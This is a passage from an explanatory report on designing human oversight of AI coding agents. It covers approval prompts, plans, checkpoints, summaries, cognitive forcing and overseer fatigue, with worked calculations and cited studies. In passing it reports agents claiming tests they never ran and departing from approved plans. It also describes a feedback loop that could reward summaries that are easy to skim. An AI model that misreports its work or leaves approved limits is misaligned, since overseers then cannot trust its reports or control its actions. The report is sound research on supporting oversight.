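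The rule can also compare a quick prompt with a proper review. The table assumes that a two-minute review catches 60% of errors, which is an invented figure, and shows the average time each option saves or wastes per action:

| Chance of error | 10-second prompt, 14% caught | 2-minute review, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 seconds wasted | 111 seconds wasted |
| 1% | 10 seconds saved | 34 seconds wasted |
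| 5% | 91 seconds saved | 312 seconds saved |

With these numbers, the quick prompt is the best choice only when the chance of error is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Below that range, the agent should act without asking, and above it, the developer should review the action properly. Most current approval prompts are quick ones.

### Which actions to ask about

Designers rarely know the exact chance of an error, so they need simpler signs of risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests five: whether the user can undo the action, whether it affects other people or systems, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in this setting. All five help estimate the chance of an error or the size of the loss, but none covers whether the user would notice the error.

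The guide advises that irreversible actions should always need approval, but a prompt such as "Delete 4,012 temporary files?" gives the developer almost no way to tell whether the list is right. If software first found that three of the files weren't temporary and showed only those, the developer could make a sensible decision.

Another option is to make the action reversible. If restoring the deleted files from a backup cut the loss from four hours to five minutes, a 10-second prompt would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above about 24%, so the backup could replace the prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that users care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

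Designers can also let the software decide the clearest cases without asking the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes sorting actions into those the agent should carry out, those it should ask about and those it should refuse. Users see fewer prompts, but a dangerous action wrongly sorted into the first group goes ahead without the user seeing it.

Sorting by type of action also needs care. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that moving money, deleting data, handling passwords and sending messages should each have an explicit rule, though the rules can differ. A developer might let the agent delete its own test files freely but want to read every email before it goes to a customer.

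Some harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. An agent may have permission to read customer records and send email, but a prompt that shows only the email address won't reveal that the agent has attached the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links earlier actions to their combined consequence, instead of listing the same facts chronologically. Here, the screen might read "This email would send 2,300 customer records outside the company."

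### Fewer decisions, made earlier

A plan lets the user make one decision about many actions. If a developer reads "subtract the refund after tax" in the plan and knows it should be before tax, they can correct the mistake in a sentence, before the agent writes 300 lines of code that depend on it. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than approval prompts, which may mean they read plans more closely.

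Approving a plan gives little protection if the agent then drops or changes steps, as agents often did in the study of real coding sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends limits that stay in place when the agent changes its plan. For example, if a developer has approved changes only to the refund code, the software should stop the agent from editing the tax code, even if a revised plan calls for that.

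The agent can also pause partway through a task so the user can check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) used a mathematical model to decide when users should confirm an agent's work during a long task. In an experiment with 48 people, confirming at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Early checks save time because the agent has less work to redo. If an agent makes an error at a random point in a three-hour task, it will work for another hour and a half on average before a check at the end, but only half an hour if the user checks every hour.

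These pauses should come when the user has something to judge. After an hour, a developer can check a few sample invoices against the correct totals, but they can't judge much from a half-written function.

### Summaries and detail on request

Between decisions, a short summary with detail on request lets people read closely only where they need to. In the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, summaries were much less demanding to read than raw traces. But people have to know when to open the detail, and most people in the 2025 experiment on factual questions never opened a source.

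The top of a summary should show whatever might give the user a reason to look further. "46 tests passed, 2 skipped" does this better than "Refunds added and tested". Software should take the figures from the action trace, because agents sometimes report tests they never ran.

The type of summary may matter too. A gist summary gives the general meaning, while a verbatim summary keeps the details. For the billing program, the gist might be "Refunds now reduce the tax as well as the price", and the verbatim version would list each function that changed and the new totals.

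In the main experiment of *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), 54 people chose between two options in invented scenarios by uncovering facts one at a time, losing points for each one. Some had a chatbot that summarised their notes, either as gist or verbatim, and others had no chatbot.

People with a chatbot chose the better option more often. The benefit was largest when the important facts came in random order, and in that case gist summaries helped more than verbatim ones. People with gist summaries also felt more confident about the information.

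The summaries didn't reduce how much people read, though. People with a chatbot uncovered significantly more facts than those without one. Gist seemed slightly better at helping people stop at the right time (44% compared with 42%), but the difference could easily be chance. After each summary, the chatbot also asked people about their priorities or what they still needed to know, so those questions may have produced some of the benefit.

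The experiment is only indirect evidence about agents, because participants read summaries of notes they had written themselves. A developer reads an agent's summary to learn about work they haven't seen, so they can't tell what it leaves out. Quan and Chin suggest using gist when information is unpredictable and more detail when it follows a clear pattern. That could be bad advice for approvals, since a developer who is unsure about a deletion needs to see exactly what the agent will delete. Gist seems better suited to progress updates.

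### Should detail taper off?

Users often say they want less detail once an agent has proved reliable, as the people in the car assistant study did. Less detail would spare them explanations of things they already know. Quan and Chin cite earlier work in which adjusting the depth of information helped people trust a system appropriately and perform better. But in the research on language-model agents described so far, nobody has tested a display that gradually shows less detail over weeks of use.

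Proving that an agent is reliable takes longer than people might expect. If an agent does 50 tasks without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below the 0.5% in the first example, someone would need to see about 600 error-free tasks in a row.

Even that assumes the person would notice every error. If they catch only 14% of errors, they would need about 4,300 tasks without noticing one. A log of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent is ready for less supervision. Automatic tests, or a careful review of a random sample, would give a better estimate.

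The strongest objection to tapering is that it can hide a new kind of failure. An agent that has written hundreds of correct tests may still make mistakes the first time it handles a refund in another currency, and by then the developer may see only a green line. To reduce this risk, the display could taper separately for each type of task and return to full detail when the task, the tools or the model changes.

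Adapting the display to the user's trust is riskier than adapting it to the agent's record. Someone who trusts the agent too much would see less detail, find fewer errors and have even less reason to doubt it. The same could happen if the software treated fast approvals as a sign that the user needed less information. Users should be able to hide routine updates, but the display should keep showing failed tests and departures from the plan.

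### Making people think before they accept

Another approach, cognitive forcing, deliberately adds effort, for example by having people answer before they see the AI's advice.

An early test, from before the current generation of language models, shows both the benefit and the cost. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. These are the results for identifying the ingredient:

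| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. It made no real difference to accuracy across all meals, so its value depends on how much more the AI's errors matter than its correct answers.

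People rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64). They also trusted and liked it slightly less, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard when the task was choosing the best replacement, but it helped everyone else about as much at identifying the ingredient.

More recent tests with language models are less encouraging. In the 2025 experiment on factual claims described earlier, people who had to judge the AI's steps and rate its documents made the least accurate decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to reviewing an agent's plan. In it, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained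 an error, such as a missing step.

One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only when compared with those who did the "what if" exercise, not with those who clicked "Proceed". Workload was about the same in all four groups. People rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

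A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to show the opposite, with accuracy at 33% for people who looked for assumptions and 52% for those who just clicked "Proceed". It also reverses another result. People were less accurate when the plan contained an error in the unadjusted figures, but appear more accurate in the adjusted ones. The analysis may have counted wrong answers as right and vice versa, which would explain both reversals. If so, the adjusted figures would support asking about assumptions. Unless the researchers confirm this, the experiment is weak evidence for using the exercise.

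Users may also turn off checks that take extra effort, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts. Suppose adding a question doubles the share of errors users catch, from 14% to 28%. If more than half of users then switch the question off and check nothing, users as a group will catch fewer errors than with the original prompt. Designers should keep such questions for a few important decisions and measure how many people leave them on.

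### Making errors cheaper to find

Designers can also make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the likely benefit. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people chose the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI.

People accepted fewer wrong answers in the large mazes when the AI highlighted its route. The highlighted route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, perhaps because people could solve those fairly easily themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help even in the large mazes, because people had to trace the route themselves. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

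The best display turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong answer. That group was very small, and the error was unusually easy to show because anyone can see that a route through a wall is impossible. A misunderstood tax rule is not so easy to see in an agent's reasoning trace.

The later experiments with mathematics diagrams and links to sources also suggest that explanations help most when they make checking easier. A billing agent could show the developer three invoices with the old and new totals side by side. The developer might be able to check one in a minute, whereas three paragraphs on why the new code is correct would take longer to read and provide weaker evidence.

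A list of the agent's assumptions, and of anything it looked for and didn't find, can also make its work easier to check. For example, the agent might write "I found no rule for partial refunds, so I treated them like full refunds." The developer may be able to correct that assumption in seconds.

However, the agent can list only the assumptions it recognises. In the Magentic-UI study, a list of requirements and assumptions raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. A billing agent's list should therefore show a green tick only beside items that a test has confirmed.

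### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

A good display can save attention, but in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor needs to know the subject, follow what is happening and think critically. When the agent does most of the work, the supervisor gets less practice at all three and becomes less able to step in when something goes wrong. The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out the same problem with earlier automated systems.

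They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on user feedback. If tired users approve whatever looks convincing, and the developer counts their approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would then make it even easier to approve without checking.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. The evidence that people tire during a session is fairly strong, but the evidence that supervising agents damages their skills over the long term is much weaker. For example, the paper cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, which is quite different from supervising an agent. The training loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

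One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results to read, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. Despite this difference, people can still learn, as they did in the study of hidden defects, though adaptation may depend on whether they find out what they missed.

The paper proposes many remedies, most of which have little direct evidence from agents:

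| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence from language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Ask the user to answer first or name an assumption | Mixed results from the tests of factual claims and writing plans |
| Planted errors | Add known errors and see whether the user catches them | Anthropic used one to measure catch rates, not to improve them |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Limit how long one person monitors an agent | Apparently none, though research on simpler monitoring tasks supports shorter sessions |
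| Training | Teach people which errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue | No direct test, but people did better after seeing their results |
| Practice without AI | Have people regularly do the task themselves | Apparently none |

Planted errors are one of the more promising ideas, because they could improve attention as well as measure it. Adding about four harmless fakes to every 100 real prompts would make about one prompt in 20 look dangerous instead of one in 100. In the earlier calculation, that change raised a careful reviewer's catch rate from 10% to 32%. This would work only if people couldn't tell the fakes from real errors and took both equally seriously. Reviewing the fakes would also use up some of their limited attention.

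It could also harm employees' relationship with their managers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that measuring how well people supervise agents is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Employees who expected this might refuse more harmless actions to avoid missing a fake. A team could agree in advance to use the results only for scheduling breaks and improving the display.

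Breaks, shifts and audits have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired. A question such as "What would change your mind?" only helps if the person still has the energy to think about it.

Employers can undermine all of these remedies by rewarding people for the number of tasks they finish, because anyone who spends two minutes on a review is then working against their own interests. The paper recommends removing such targets and separating the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from its approval. A developer working alone would find that separation difficult, but a larger team could have a colleague review the most serious changes.

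### A display for a three-hour task

Suppose the billing agent needs three hours to add refunds and correct the balances of existing customers. The developer wants to do other work in the meantime. Here is one way to use about 25 minutes of their attention:

| When | What the developer sees | What they do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A nine-step plan, three assumptions and the files the agent may change | Correct the plan and approve it | 5 minutes |
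| During the task | One line showing the current step and any problem | Other work | Almost none |
| After 1 hour | Three sample invoices, with the agent's new totals hidden | Work out one total, then compare it with the agent's | 3 minutes |
| After about 2 hours | A request to change real customer balances | Check the exact change and a few affected customers | 2 minutes |
| End | A report with problems and unanswered questions first | Review the work and decide whether to use it | 15 minutes |

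By comparison, 60 approval prompts an hour at 10 seconds each would take 30 minutes over the whole task and interrupt the developer 180 times. Nobody has tested this combination of features, and the times are rough guesses.

One of the initial assumptions might be that refunds are deducted from the after-tax price. The developer corrects this before the agent writes any code. The agent can then read files, edit the refund code and run tests without asking. Software blocks it from changing anything outside the approved files.

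During the task, the status line might read "Step 4 of 9: writing tests. Nothing needs your attention." The line changes colour if a test keeps failing or the agent leaves the plan. When the developer comes back, a brief replay shows what has changed since they last looked. Both features come from Sidekick, which helped people catch errors in the spreadsheet test.

Checking the sample invoices after the first hour is worthwhile if an early mistake is reasonably likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has misunderstood the refund rule, the developer has a 50% chance of noticing the mistake, and finding it now would save two hours of repairs. The check would take three minutes and save six on average. One sample should have a refund equal to the charge, which would expose code that ignores refunds.

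The change to customer balances needs its own prompt because a mistake would affect real people. If the change has a 2% chance of being wrong, the developer would catch 60% of mistakes, and a repair would take four hours, a two-minute check saves nearly three minutes of repair time on average. If a backup could restore the balances in five minutes, the check would save less than four seconds. The agent could then make the change and report it afterwards, unless the program automatically emails customers their new balances, since restoring a backup wouldn't undo those emails.

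The final report could begin like this:

- 46 tests passed and 2 were skipped because the payment service was unavailable.
- The agent left out step 7, which was to compare last year's invoices with the new totals.
- The agent found no rule for partial refunds and treated them like full refunds.
- 312 customer balances changed, and the largest change was $1,840.

Each line links to the relevant test, file or customer record. Below these lines are a short summary of the work and the exact code changes, with the full action trace and any available reasoning trace at the bottom. The developer can open the traces if something looks wrong, but the first four lines already give them plenty to investigate. If the agent finishes at six in the evening, the developer can review the new refund code after a night's sleep.
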